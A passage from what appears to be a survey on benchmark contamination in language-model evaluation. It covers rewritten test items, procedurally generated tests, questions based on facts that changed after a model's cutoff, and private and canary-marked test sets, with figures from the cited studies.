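GPT-4o rewrote the questions using 20 strategies. Sixteen of these, 11 single changes and 5 combinations, kept the meaning of the questions. The other four altered it, and the researchers tried them only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

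The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the test with 20,000 ordinary instruction examples and trained for one pass. For intensive contamination, they trained on the test alone for three passes. Accuracy on the original questions rose in all 50 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.8 to 92.9 points.

### Results for each strategy

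These are the averages over the ten models, with resistance under intensive contamination.

| Strategy | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 0.860 |
| Relevant context added | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.861 |
| Sentence structure changed | 0.899 | 0.897 | 0.910 | 0.858 |
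| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Typing errors | 0.913 | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.880 | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| Translation into French | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.801 | 0.863 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Choices paraphrased | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Wrong choices added | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| Choices reordered | 0.850 | 0.897 | 0.814 | 0.868 |
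| Clean-Eval: structure, synonyms, back-translation | 0.893 | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.861 |
| ITD: context, structure, synonyms, paraphrased choices | 0.846 | 0.917 | 0.836 | 0.877 |
| MPA: ITD plus added and reordered choices | 0.719 | 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| MPA's question changes, in Chinese | 0.780 | 0.898 | 0.752 | 0.876 |
| Paraphrased and added choices, in Chinese | 0.726 | 0.875 | 0.697 | 0.865 |
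| Mimicking | 0.763 | 0.941 | 0.696 | 0.893 |
| Extension: recall and understanding | 0.766 | 0.976 | 0.655 | 0.965 |
| Extension: application | 0.728 | 0.950 | 0.658 | 0.930 |
| Extension: analysis | 0.763 | 0.974 | 0.666 | 0.964 |

The unchanged MMLU has a resistance of 0.852 because the models already answered most questions correctly before contamination, which could change only the remaining answers. Rewriting the questions can therefore raise resistance by at most 0.148, to 1. MPA achieves a quarter of that increase, but it also changes 31% of the clean models' results.

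Small edits raise resistance even less than the ARC column suggests. Replacing words with synonyms appears to raise it from 0.870 to 0.902, but about nine-tenths of this gain comes from one model, Yi-1.5-6B, which memorised the original test unusually well. MPA and ITD brought statistically significant gains on some benchmarks, but no strategy that kept the meaning did so on all five.

Under intensive contamination, the best strategy had a resistance score of 0.742 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.687 for the unchanged test. On GSM8K, the scores were 0.771 and 0.737. The strategies ranked similarly under mild contamination.

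RepliQA seems to be an exception, because translating it into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959, with a fidelity of 0.962. But clean models could answer hardly any of its questions, as the published figures for Yi-1.5-34B show. Mild contamination changed 83.9% of this model's results and raised its accuracy by 83.1 points, so 0.4% of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Those were 10.5% of the answers it had right before contamination, which puts its clean accuracy at about 3.8%. The same calculation gives an average of about 3.5% for the ten models. A test that no model could answer would therefore have a fidelity of 0.965 and a resistance of 1. The translation may have blocked the memorised answers, or it may have produced a test that contaminated models could not answer either.

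Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, describe the same weakness in a related metric for methods that suppress memorised answers during text generation. When they averaged the error over all questions, a hypothetical method that made the model fail everything beat several real ones. It came last when they grouped the questions by how often the clean model solved them and weighted each group equally. A similar correction to fidelity could average the questions a clean model got right separately from those it got wrong, then weight the two averages equally. The impossible version of RepliQA would then score 0.5.

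### Why no strategy did well on both

The formulas allow both high fidelity and high resistance, but in practice the features that keep a question equally difficult also help a model recognise it. A model that has learned that the Sun influences waves can use this fact in any paraphrase. Reordering the choices makes a memorised letter useless, but a model that memorised the answer's text can still pick it.

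Heavier rewriting can change a question's meaning. The correct answer to the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" is that it depends on the country. MPA added context about democracy in the United States and changed the question to the voting age there, which made the original answer wrong. An analysis extension turned a request for the products of a simple chemical reaction into a comparison of several reactions. A human expert rejected the answer supplied with a recall extension of an MMLU question about ethics.

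The extensions may also have high resistance because their questions are very easy. If every model answered every new question correctly, contamination could change nothing, and resistance would be 1. Fidelity would equal the clean models' accuracy on the originals, which was about 67% on MMLU by the calculation used for RepliQA. The extensions for recall and analysis came close to these values, with fidelities of 0.655 and 0.666 and resistances of 0.965 and 0.964. Yang's results also suggest this explanation, since questions from Auto-Dataset, the method behind these strategies, were easier than AdEval's, which roughly matched the originals in difficulty. The models' accuracy on the extended questions would show whether they were that easy, and papers that report resistance should report this accuracy too.

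### Low fidelity does not have to mean a bad question

Sun and colleagues accept that a rewritten test with low fidelity can still be good, but they object that someone then has to check whether the answers are still correct and the difficulty still suitable, so the process is no longer fully automatic. This objection is fair for rewrites that were supposed to keep the original meaning, but weaker for new questions, which need checking anyway. Fidelity is also measured against the old benchmark, including its errors, so repairing a faulty question can lower it.

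A model's results can change even when the question's meaning does not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with random sampling turned off so that only the wording could make a difference. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but on up to 23% of questions the most common result across the wordings differed from the result on the original. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by half a point while 16.5% of its results changed. These figures include switches between a wrong answer and no attempt, which fidelity would not count. Even so, a fidelity of 0.9 may reflect the model's sensitivity to wording more than the quality of the rewrite.

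Random sampling adds further noise. If a model solves a question with probability p, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half when p = 0.5. Hou and colleagues ran the same clean model twice on the same GSM8K questions, sampling one answer each time, and 19% of the results differed. A pipeline that sampled answers this way would report a fidelity of 0.81 for an unchanged test. With 50 answers per question, the average difference in the estimated probability of success fell to 0.041. This noise probably had little effect on Sun and colleagues' results, since they scored multiple-choice questions by the most probable option. They also measured a fidelity of 0.985 after translating GSM8K into Chinese and back, which suggests that little noise was present.

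Resistance has a similar problem, because fine-tuning changes some results for reasons unrelated to leaked answers. Mild contamination raised Falcon3-10B's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.8 points but changed 18.3% of its results, and nearly as many got worse as got better. Comparing the contaminated model with one fine-tuned on unrelated data would help separate these changes from the benefit of having seen the test.

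### Fine-tuning is an imperfect stand-in for pretraining

The experiment probably exaggerates how much a light leak raises scores. Mild contamination is meant to imitate a developer who accidentally lets a test into the pretraining data, but the test made up 11% to 17% of the training examples, depending on the benchmark. In the Soofi S accident, the leaked items were at most about 0.05% of the data. Fine-tuning also comes last, so there is no later training that could make the model forget the test.

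It may also make rewriting look more effective than it is. Each fine-tuned model was trained on one wording of each question, but web data can contain several, and a model trained on several should recognise a new one more easily.

Experiments in the opposite direction support this concern. Hou and colleagues trained models on paraphrased GSM8K questions and tested them on the originals. Compared with clean models, training on paraphrases changed the chances of solving each question by 70% to 89% as much as training on exact copies did. The paraphrased examples kept the original worked solutions, so rewording those as well might have reduced the effect. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) also reports inflated scores on original questions after training on paraphrases, in models that process images as well as text.

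The supposedly clean models may also have seen some of the questions before, since four of the five benchmarks had been public for years and the checks for earlier exposure are fallible. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), three other detection methods averaged between 47% and 57% on contaminated models that had gone through further reinforcement learning; guessing would score 50%. If a model had already learned from some of the questions, further training on them would change fewer results, and resistance would look too high.

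Rewritten questions can still be useful alongside the originals. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes, such as new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause, before any scoring, and reporting both scores with their uncertainty. A large gap between the scores suggests that the model depends on familiar wording or templates. A small gap is less informative, because leaked material may have helped the model equally on both versions.

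## Generating test items from code and random seeds

In procedural generation, a program writes new test problems, so the pipeline doesn't need old ones. The program takes a random seed (a number) and a difficulty setting, and outputs a problem with its correct answer. New problems are very easy to generate, so each test can use different ones, and copies of earlier tests are of little help to a model. Training on the generator's output can still raise the model's score a lot.

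### From a seed to a problem

In a generator for the baker problem, the difficulty setting could fix the range for each number, such as 2 to 9 trays. The seed starts a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. If the program draws 7 trays, 12 rolls per tray and 59 rolls sold, it inserts these numbers into a template, calculates 7 × 12 − 59 and stores 25 as the answer. If the baker would sell more rolls than there are, the program draws new numbers.

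*ARC-GEN* (2025) uses code to generate test items for the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a `generate()` function whose arguments describe features such as the position, size and colour of every box. The program fills any argument left blank with random values, so a designer can fix some features and vary the others.

The Caesar cipher, an even simpler case, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "rakibo zlmqwe" into "udnler coptzh". For *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) built a small benchmark from 25 English texts and 25 texts of nonsense words, with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. They argue that a contamination-resistant test should measure some ability, keep changing so that exposure gives no advantage, stay equally difficult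 as it changes, and take little effort to renew.

In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 82% of the English items at shift 3 but 34% at shift 9. It solved 16% and 18% of the nonsense-word items at those shifts. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference between shifts to contamination, because shift 3 is more common on the web than the others. The encoding results support this explanation, since GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of the English texts at shift 3 and none at shift 6. The decoding results are harder to interpret because a model can guess an English word from a few of its letters.

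If their explanation is right, the cipher fails their second criterion, because web examples with the same shift were enough to give GPT-4o an advantage even if it had never seen the test items.

### How BeyondBench checks its answers

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates test items procedurally for 44 tasks. The easy suite has 29 tasks on lists of numbers, such as sorting them or finding the median. The medium suite has 5 kinds of number sequence in 49 variations, and the hard suite has 10 kinds of puzzle in 68 variations. The puzzles include Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and N-Queens, where the model has to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another.

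For the list tasks, the program calculates the answer directly. Puzzles are harder to score because many have several solutions, and checking against a single stored answer would reject the others. BeyondBench therefore runs a constraint solver, a program that searches for every arrangement the rules allow, and accepts any of them. For example, there are two ways to place four queens on a 4 × 4 board so that none attacks another, and both count as correct. If the solver finds no solution, the pipeline discards the problem.

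The pipeline also leaves out problems whose answers would not fit within the model's output limit. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 12 tokens to write. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens, but twelve need 4,095 moves, or about 49,000 tokens.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models available in 2025. The best open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 93.3% on the easy suite, 75.3% on the medium suite and 59.4% on the hard suite. GPT-5 scored 97.3%, 81.7% and 71.7%, but it could use tools such as code execution. Without tools, GPT-5 averaged 66.8% over the three suites, compared with 76.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. With tools, GPT-5 averaged 83.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 83.2%. GPT-5's lead on the leaderboard therefore came from its access to tools, and generating new test items does not correct for that advantage.

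The study also reports that models scoring above 90% on GSM8K reach only about 50% on BeyondBench, and concludes that older benchmarks overestimate reasoning ability. That may well be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because Sudoku and sorting are different tasks from school word problems. A model that had never seen GSM8K could show the same gap.

### How likely a repeated problem is

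Suppose a generator can produce N different problems, all equally likely, and k of them are in a model's training data. Each problem drawn for a test has a probability of k/N of being one of those, so a test of m problems contains on average

mk/N

problems that the model has already seen. For N = 10¹², k = 10⁶ and m = 1,000, this is 0.001. Only about one such test in a thousand would contain even one repeated problem.

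A test overlaps much more with the training data when N is small. If the baker's program chooses from 20 possible values for the number of trays, 20 for the rolls per tray and 100 for the number sold, N is 40,000. If 10,000 of these problems are in the training data, a test of 1,000 problems would include, on average, 250 that are also in the training data.

Some generators in use are this small. *LoGRA* (2026), which presents a method for training language models, generated 5,000 training problems about putting the words of a sentence in order. Removing duplicates and overlaps with the test left 4,334. If all problems were equally likely, this suggests an N of roughly 17,000. The formula predicts about 6 overlaps with a test of 25 questions, and 4 of the 25 dropped out.

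In the formula, N must be the number of different problems. Srivastava and colleagues report more than 10¹⁵ possibilities for every task, but they count combinations of parameters and seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem. For example, their N-Queens boards range from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12, which gives only nine different problems unless the program adds starting constraints.

Different problems can be semantic duplicates. BeyondBench gets some of its variety by swapping the digits in a Sudoku, and a single puzzle has 9! = 362,880 such versions. Suppose the 10¹² problems in the first example were Sudokus that each came in all these versions. Only about 2.8 million puzzles would differ in more than their digits, and a million leaked problems would cover about 30% of them. On average, around 300 of the 1,000 test problems would have a semantic duplicate in the training data, although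 the expected number of exact duplicates would still be 0.001.

The seed can also leak. The main BeyondBench results all use seed 42, and the code is public, so anyone can generate the same test. If that test ends up in a model's training data, the model will have trained on every question. A large N does not help in this case, because the test is no longer a fresh random draw. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing new seeds after the model's training has ended and keeping them private until the test is over. Running older models on the new seeds keeps the scores comparable. Evaluators can also compare scores on public and private seeds to look for leaks.

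### Training on the generator

The mk/N formula covers only repeated problems. Practice on the template helps a model with the baker's sums whatever the numbers are. Practice also helps when a generator has 10¹² possible problems, if a handful of procedures solves them all.

Srivastava and colleagues measured this effect on their own benchmark. They generated 66,000 problems with seed 123, split equally among the three suites, and fine-tuned five models on them for 20 passes. They then tested the models on problems generated with seed 42. This table shows accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

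| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.5 → 78.2 | 20.8 → 51.4 | 8.1 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6 → 89.2 | 30.3 → 68.4 | 16.4 → 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.5 → 88.4 | 37.9 → 72.1 | 22.6 → 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 76.8 | 15.5 → 42.8 | 8.0 → 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.5 → 94.2 | 63.4 → 81.4 | 52.1 → 66.8 |

After training, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher on the easy and medium suites than Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times its size, which scored 80.5% and 46.2% without that training. The paper reports that the 7B model's overall accuracy rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, but its three suite scores after training average 62.1%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. A fifth of the training data produced more than half of the overall gain.

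The gains on the hard suite were smaller, but still large relative to the starting scores. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, more than doubled its accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues regard the smaller gains as a sign of resistance, and argue that training cannot overcome the difficulty of NP-complete problems, which have no known fast general solution method. But NP-completeness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, and the puzzles in the test are small.

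Another experiment in the paper shows that the design prevents models from finding the answers online, although methods for solving such puzzles are available there. Web search raised GPT-5's scores by 16 to 17 points on three sets of published mathematics problems but by at most 1.5 points on the hard suite.

A designer can try to change the procedure needed to solve a problem. *AlgoBench* (2026) automatically turns existing programming problems into new ones, each of which must need a different algorithm or time complexity, so knowing the original solution is not enough. The benchmark has 598 variants, each with a reference solution and a slow brute-force program to check it against. Changing the procedure deals with semantic duplicates of the source problems much better than changing the numbers does, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of problems altered in the same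 way.

### Public generators as training environments

Developers have good reason to train on generators, because reinforcement learning needs many problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, a verifier scores the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 generators with verifiers for this purpose and suggested using them for evaluation as well. *TRON* (2026) lists three other collections of text problems, SynLogic, Enigmata and RLVE, and adds 520 environments with images. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses generated problems differently, training models on written-out solutions.

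These collections overlap with the benchmarks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses Reasoning Gym tasks that include the Caesar cipher, the Tower of Hanoi, a small Sudoku and cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for digits). Each of these four task types also appears in BeyondBench or in Musawi and Lu's test. A newer model may therefore score high on the cipher because it was trained on that type of task, whereas GPT-4o was not.

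### Contamination or learning the skill?

Srivastava and colleagues say that their benchmark resists only the memorisation of exact problems, and that learning a general method from similar problems is genuine learning. Stojanovski and colleagues likewise claim that procedural generation removes concerns about memorisation. This view has considerable merit, because a model that can solve any Sudoku after practising on thousands of them has learned to solve Sudokus, as a person would have.

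Stojanovski and colleagues also found that some of the learning carried over to other tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on generated mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points. The same kind of training raised Llama-3.2-3B's MATH score by only 1.1 points, and both models gained half a point on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error.

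Some of this transfer may have come from learning how to present an answer. The researchers rewarded correct formatting during training and attribute part of the early rise in reward to it. They left the formatting reward out of the test scores, but the verifier still had to find the answer in the model's reply. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry could mean that it often failed. Changes in the share of answers the verifier could read would help separate this effect from the rest of the transfer.

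The opposing view is that such training is contamination even if no problem is repeated, as it is under Chai and colleagues' broad definition. The argument for this stricter view is that the score rises for a reason leaderboard readers cannot see. They would probably conclude from Qwen2.5-7B's results after training that it reasons better than a model ten times its size, when it had simply practised these tasks.

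The clearest evidence that unequal practice distorts comparisons comes from the earlier work on training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues modelled a benchmark score as

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θz + r

Here C is the computation used for pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. z is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, and it fell to 0.5 points on both after every model had trained on the same task data.

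They then produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning older models on task data. The fine-tuned models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning. After both groups trained further on the task, the difference fell to 0.6 points. This makes it hard to attribute the original gap to better architectures or cleaner data.

To correct for unequal preparation, one study fine-tuned every model on the same ample practice material before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. A generator makes this easier because it can produce as much practice material as needed. But the evaluator has to be able to fine-tune every model, which rules out many commercial ones. The score also describes the model after extra training rather than the one people use.

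Whether training on items from the generator is a problem depends on what the score is meant to show. It undermines the claim that one model reasons better than another, unless both had similar training or the gain also appears on tasks that neither was trained on. A gain on new seeds, however large, is not enough to support that claim, because it could come from skill at one puzzle or from a general improvement in reasoning.

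*GlyphBench* (2026) presents a collection of text-based games for reinforcement learning. It trains a model on 100 tasks, tests it separately on new seeds of the same tasks and on 3,100 problems from 31 Reasoning Gym tasks, and reports gains on both tests. The second test is better evidence of general improvement, though it becomes less informative as more developers include Reasoning Gym in their training data. *LoGRA* trains and tests on the same eight generators, which is reasonable for comparing training methods but would be weak evidence about reasoning in general.

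### Rubrics filled in by the generator

Most generated problems have a short answer that a program can check. The PARAMETR-Bench framework extends the method to longer scientific analyses. In each of its four main tasks, the model receives images, tables and text files produced from a seed. The model can run code and view the images over several turns before it submits a result.

A judge model scores the submission against a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the judge marks as passed or failed. Writing a rubric by hand for every seed would defeat the purpose of automatic generation, and a rubric written for an earlier seed would contain the wrong numbers. The designer therefore writes a template once, and the generator fills it in from the same data it used for the task. PARAMETR-Bench calls these templates metarubrics.

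In a task about galaxies, for example, the template includes a criterion for whether the model found a given galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light), or a value within a given interval. For one galaxy, the generator filled in the identifier GID075008, the redshift 0.02978 and the interval from 0.02928 to 0.03028. It created the same criterion for every other galaxy the model had to analyse. This keeps the rubric consistent with the task, but an error in the generator will affect every rubric it fills in, and nobody reviews them one by one.

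A generator can also make a task easier than its designer intended. In one particle-physics task, the model was supposed to read the shape of a detector from an image. A simplification in the task let Gemini 3.1 Pro work out the shape from the data without opening the image. The answer was valid, but on that seed the task did not test image reading.

### When the difficulty setting fails

PARAMETR-Bench has easy, medium and hard settings, which mostly differ in the amount of data and noise. In a trial from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored lowest on hard, as expected, but they scored higher on medium than on easy.

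The trial used only two seeds, so the reversal could be chance. Or the features that make these analyses harder for people may not make them harder for models. The scoring could also explain it. Each template has a fixed weight, shared among all the criteria it produces, so a larger dataset takes more work but each mistake loses less of the score. One wrong redshift loses a third of the template's weight with three galaxies and a thirtieth with thirty.

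BeyondBench reports a similarly unexpected result for cryptarithms, where GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. A longer word adds letters to solve for, but it can also add constraints that narrow down the answer. Designers should therefore test their difficulty settings on several models and many seeds before using them to compare scores. Otherwise, changing the settings between two versions of a test could look like a change in ability.

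### Only tasks with computable answers

The main limitation of procedural generation is that it works only where a program can determine the correct answer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that BeyondBench does not cover commonsense, causal or creative reasoning. Stojanovski and colleagues describe a similar limit for tasks that need extensive knowledge of a field or have unstructured answers. Rubric templates extend the range somewhat, but they still need to be filled in with true values. PARAMETR-Bench's developer says the method does not fit some kinds of scientific reasoning, such as choosing the next experiment or noticing a wrong assumption.

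Even within this range, a program that can solve the problem already exists, and a model that can run code may be able to write its own. When GPT-5 could run code, its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 78.4% on the Tower of Hanoi and from 12.3% to 67.2% on 9 × 9 Sudoku. In Musawi and Lu's experiments, GPT-4o wrote correct code for the cipher even though it often failed to give the right answer itself. These tests measure whether a model can write and use a solver if it has tools, and otherwise how reliably it can carry out a long procedure step by step. Few people would ask a model that can run code to carry out such a procedure without it.

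Many of the qualities that evaluations measure cannot be scored by computing a correct answer. For example, a program can change the names and numbers in a conversation about a bad business plan, but it cannot calculate whether the reply was honest advice or flattery.

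## Using material that is newer than the model or kept from it

Regenerating items on demand works only where a program can compute the answer. Questions about current events, or about points of grammar that only a linguist can judge, need another kind of protection. Designers can base questions on events more recent than the target model's training data, or they can keep the questions secret. A 2026 proposal would instead publish them in a form that models can answer but not easily train on.

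### Questions about facts that have changed

*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that generates questions about facts that changed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. The pipeline needs no human labour and takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database of claims in the form (subject, relation, object), many with start and end dates.

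Wikidata lists the footballer Lionel Messi as a member of Paris Saint-Germain until 30 June 2023 and of Inter Miami from 15 July 2023. The pipeline sorts the claims for each subject and relation by date and looks for an object (here, the club) that changed after the cutoff. It drops cases in which the old object returns, as when a player rejoins a former club. It then searches the Wikipedia article's history for a version saved after the change and keeps that version if its summary names both Messi and Inter Miami. A template turns the claim into a question about which team Messi belongs to, and the target model receives both the question and the article.

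Some harder versions require two articles to answer a question, such as who coaches Messi's team. Others include as many as seven unrelated articles. Human checkers judged about 97% of the answers correct.

Most of the 12 models in the study did worse on facts from after their cutoff. The multiple-choice version includes the outdated answer as an option. Over the period studied, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflates scores on older facts, because a model can answer from memory without understanding the article.

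The outdated answers suggest another explanation for part of the drop. The model's memory agrees with the article when a fact is old but contradicts it when the fact is new, so the newer questions also test whether a model answers from the article rather than from memory. Mistral-Nemo's outdated answers rose by 6.9 points, which is more than enough to account for the 5.5-point fall in its correct ones. Questions about invented people, like those in RepliQA, would make a better baseline because the model has no memory of them to help or mislead it.

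### News written into old test items

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoreEval*, use recent events to update existing benchmarks. They applied the method to five classification tasks, such as detecting irony in tweets or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the people, places and organisations from an item.
2. The pipeline looks these up in GDELT, a database of world events, and a language model summarises the recent news about them.
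3. The model replaces the facts in the item with new ones and rewrites the text, keeping the original label.
4. A checking step looks for false statements and for texts that no longer fit the label, and sends faulty items back for another attempt.

For example, the pipeline could turn a tweet against one climate agreement into a tweet against a more recent one and keep the label "against".

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models on the test items with their labels. The table shows the resulting rise in F1 score, averaged over the eight models and five tasks. F1 is scored out of 100 and combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with how often the model is right when it assigns that label.

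| Fine-tuning data | Original items | Reworded items | Items updated with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set alone, compared with no fine-tuning | 22.5 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Training and test sets, compared with the training set alone | 7.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The comparison that includes the training set measures leaked answers better, because both models have practised the task. In that comparison, most of the protection came from rewording, which alone removed 5.6 of the 7.6 points, while the news removed only one more. The 7.3 points that remained after fine-tuning on the test set alone probably come mainly from practice with the task, which is distribution-level exposure.

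Rewording helped much more here than in Sun and colleagues' experiments with 20 rewriting strategies. One possible reason is that a label such as "irony" belongs to one text, whereas a model learns a fact from a leaked science question that it can use however the question is worded.

Without any planted contamination, open models scored 3.62 points lower on the updated items than on the originals, and proprietary models scored 5.42 points lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models may be more contaminated. They also acknowledge that new events can change how people express emotions and opinions, which could make the updated items harder. Human checkers rated 94% to 97% of a sample as accurate, so errors in the updated items could also explain part of the drop.

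### What a cutoff date leaves open

A stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. In the AntiLeakBench study, some models' performance began to decline before their official cutoff, probably because text about an event takes months to accumulate on the web. A model may also already know a fact that the pipeline treats as new. Messi announced his move to Miami in June 2023, more than five weeks before the start date in Wikidata, so a model whose training data ended on 1 July could have read about it.

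For CoreEval, Zhao and colleagues searched only for news published after the release of the newest open model in their study. This is safer than relying on a stated cutoff, because a model's weights are fixed once its developer publishes them. A company can update a model on its own servers without renaming it, so evaluators need to record the exact version they tested.

A test set that is new to one model may not be new to its successor, which could have been trained on the questions or on the news behind them. An evaluator who reuses the set therefore has to check each time that it is still new to the model being tested.

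Some problems that look new are old. Wu and colleagues criticise benchmarks built from recent exam questions and coding problems, because exam boards and websites may republish older material. If the baker problem appears in a 2026 exam, the date shows only when that copy was published, and a textbook from the 1990s may contain the same sum. AntiLeakBench avoids this because it asks about facts that have themselves changed. But its questions come from fixed templates, so a developer could train a model on thousands of earlier changes in Wikidata and raise the model's score without using any test item.

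Each new edition is also a different test. A drop from 80% in spring to 75% in autumn may mean that the autumn questions were harder. Evaluators can rerun older models on the new edition if those models are still available. But on questions about recent facts, an older model is at a disadvantage because more of its knowledge is outdated, so the comparison partly measures the age of its training data.

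### Marker strings and private items

Designers who want to reuse test items have to keep them out of training data. If the test is public, they can add a canary string, a long random sequence that lets developers identify the test's files and filter them out. The string also helps detect contamination, because a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on text containing it.

Even a cooperative developer can filter out only text that still carries the marker. Someone who posts the baker problem on a homework forum is unlikely to copy the marker too, and a person who independently writes the library version has never seen it. Markers therefore protect against accidental training on the original files, but not against semantic duplicates or exact copies posted without the marker.

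A private test doesn't depend on developers filtering it out of their training data. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents one that covers 30 languages. In one task, the model judges whether sentences written by professional linguists are grammatical. In the other, it translates English sentences into another language and back, and three judge models compare the result with the original.

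Burkert and colleagues publish their methods, prompts and results, along with 10 to 20 unused grammar examples per language, but keep the test items secret. Other researchers can build a similar test, but they can't rerun this one to check a score. The team accepts this limitation, and it freezes and numbers versions of the item set so that results remain comparable over time.

Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find, because outsiders cannot read and audit them. M-GATE shows how much the choice of items can affect scores. The linguists chose sentences that had fooled a panel of models, and the best model then reached a Matthews correlation of only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models the team retested on ordinary sentences, not selected this way, scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Burkert and colleagues report this comparison themselves, but readers of a private benchmark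 usually have to rely on its owner to run one.

### What reaches the developer

M-GATE's team has to send its secret test items to the companies that run the models. The team uses agreements that rule out training on the inputs or storing them, but not every provider offers such an agreement. The team also does not rotate its items, so exposure grows with each round of testing.

Burkert and colleagues point out that the provider receives only the sentences, without the labels. The CoreEval study supports this defence. Fine-tuning models on the test texts without labels changed average scores by between −2.8 and +1.0 points, so the texts alone gave little or no advantage. The defence is weaker for questions whose answers are easy to work out. A developer with a private set of arithmetic problems could have a strong model solve them and then train on the solutions. M-GATE's sentences are harder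 to label, but a developer could still hire linguists to label them.

An independent host could run the model on the test so that the developer never sees the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe one such system, TRUCE, which uses either a trusted party or a secure computing environment. They object that companies will often refuse to hand over a model's weights, and that such arrangements cost money and limit how often anyone can test.

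The owner of a private test may also develop models. The coding company Cursor has an internal benchmark, CursorBench, and Epoch AI says its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of its own data. *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase accidentally went into the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear and left the benchmark out of the published results. It also removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test. It later reported a score for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

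A test kept from the public can still reach its owner's training team. As with the clinical benchmark built from published case reports, contamination did not require the tasks themselves to leak.

A separate private set can limit the damage from such a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, but was later corrected to say that the training data came from a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that the company had not trained on, so the leaked test items could not supply those answers directly. Practice on the public puzzles could still have helped, because the semi-private ones have the same format.

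### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking the best models when it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation if the models are also close to the highest score they seem able to reach. They measured it in 60 benchmarks using the scores of the five best models. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of test items, the index is:

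S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R compares the gap between the models with the uncertainty in their scores. An index S near 1 means that the gap is small relative to this uncertainty. The formula uses √n instead of n so that very large tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 87% on 10,000 items, S is about 0.64. With the usual n, S would be practically zero.

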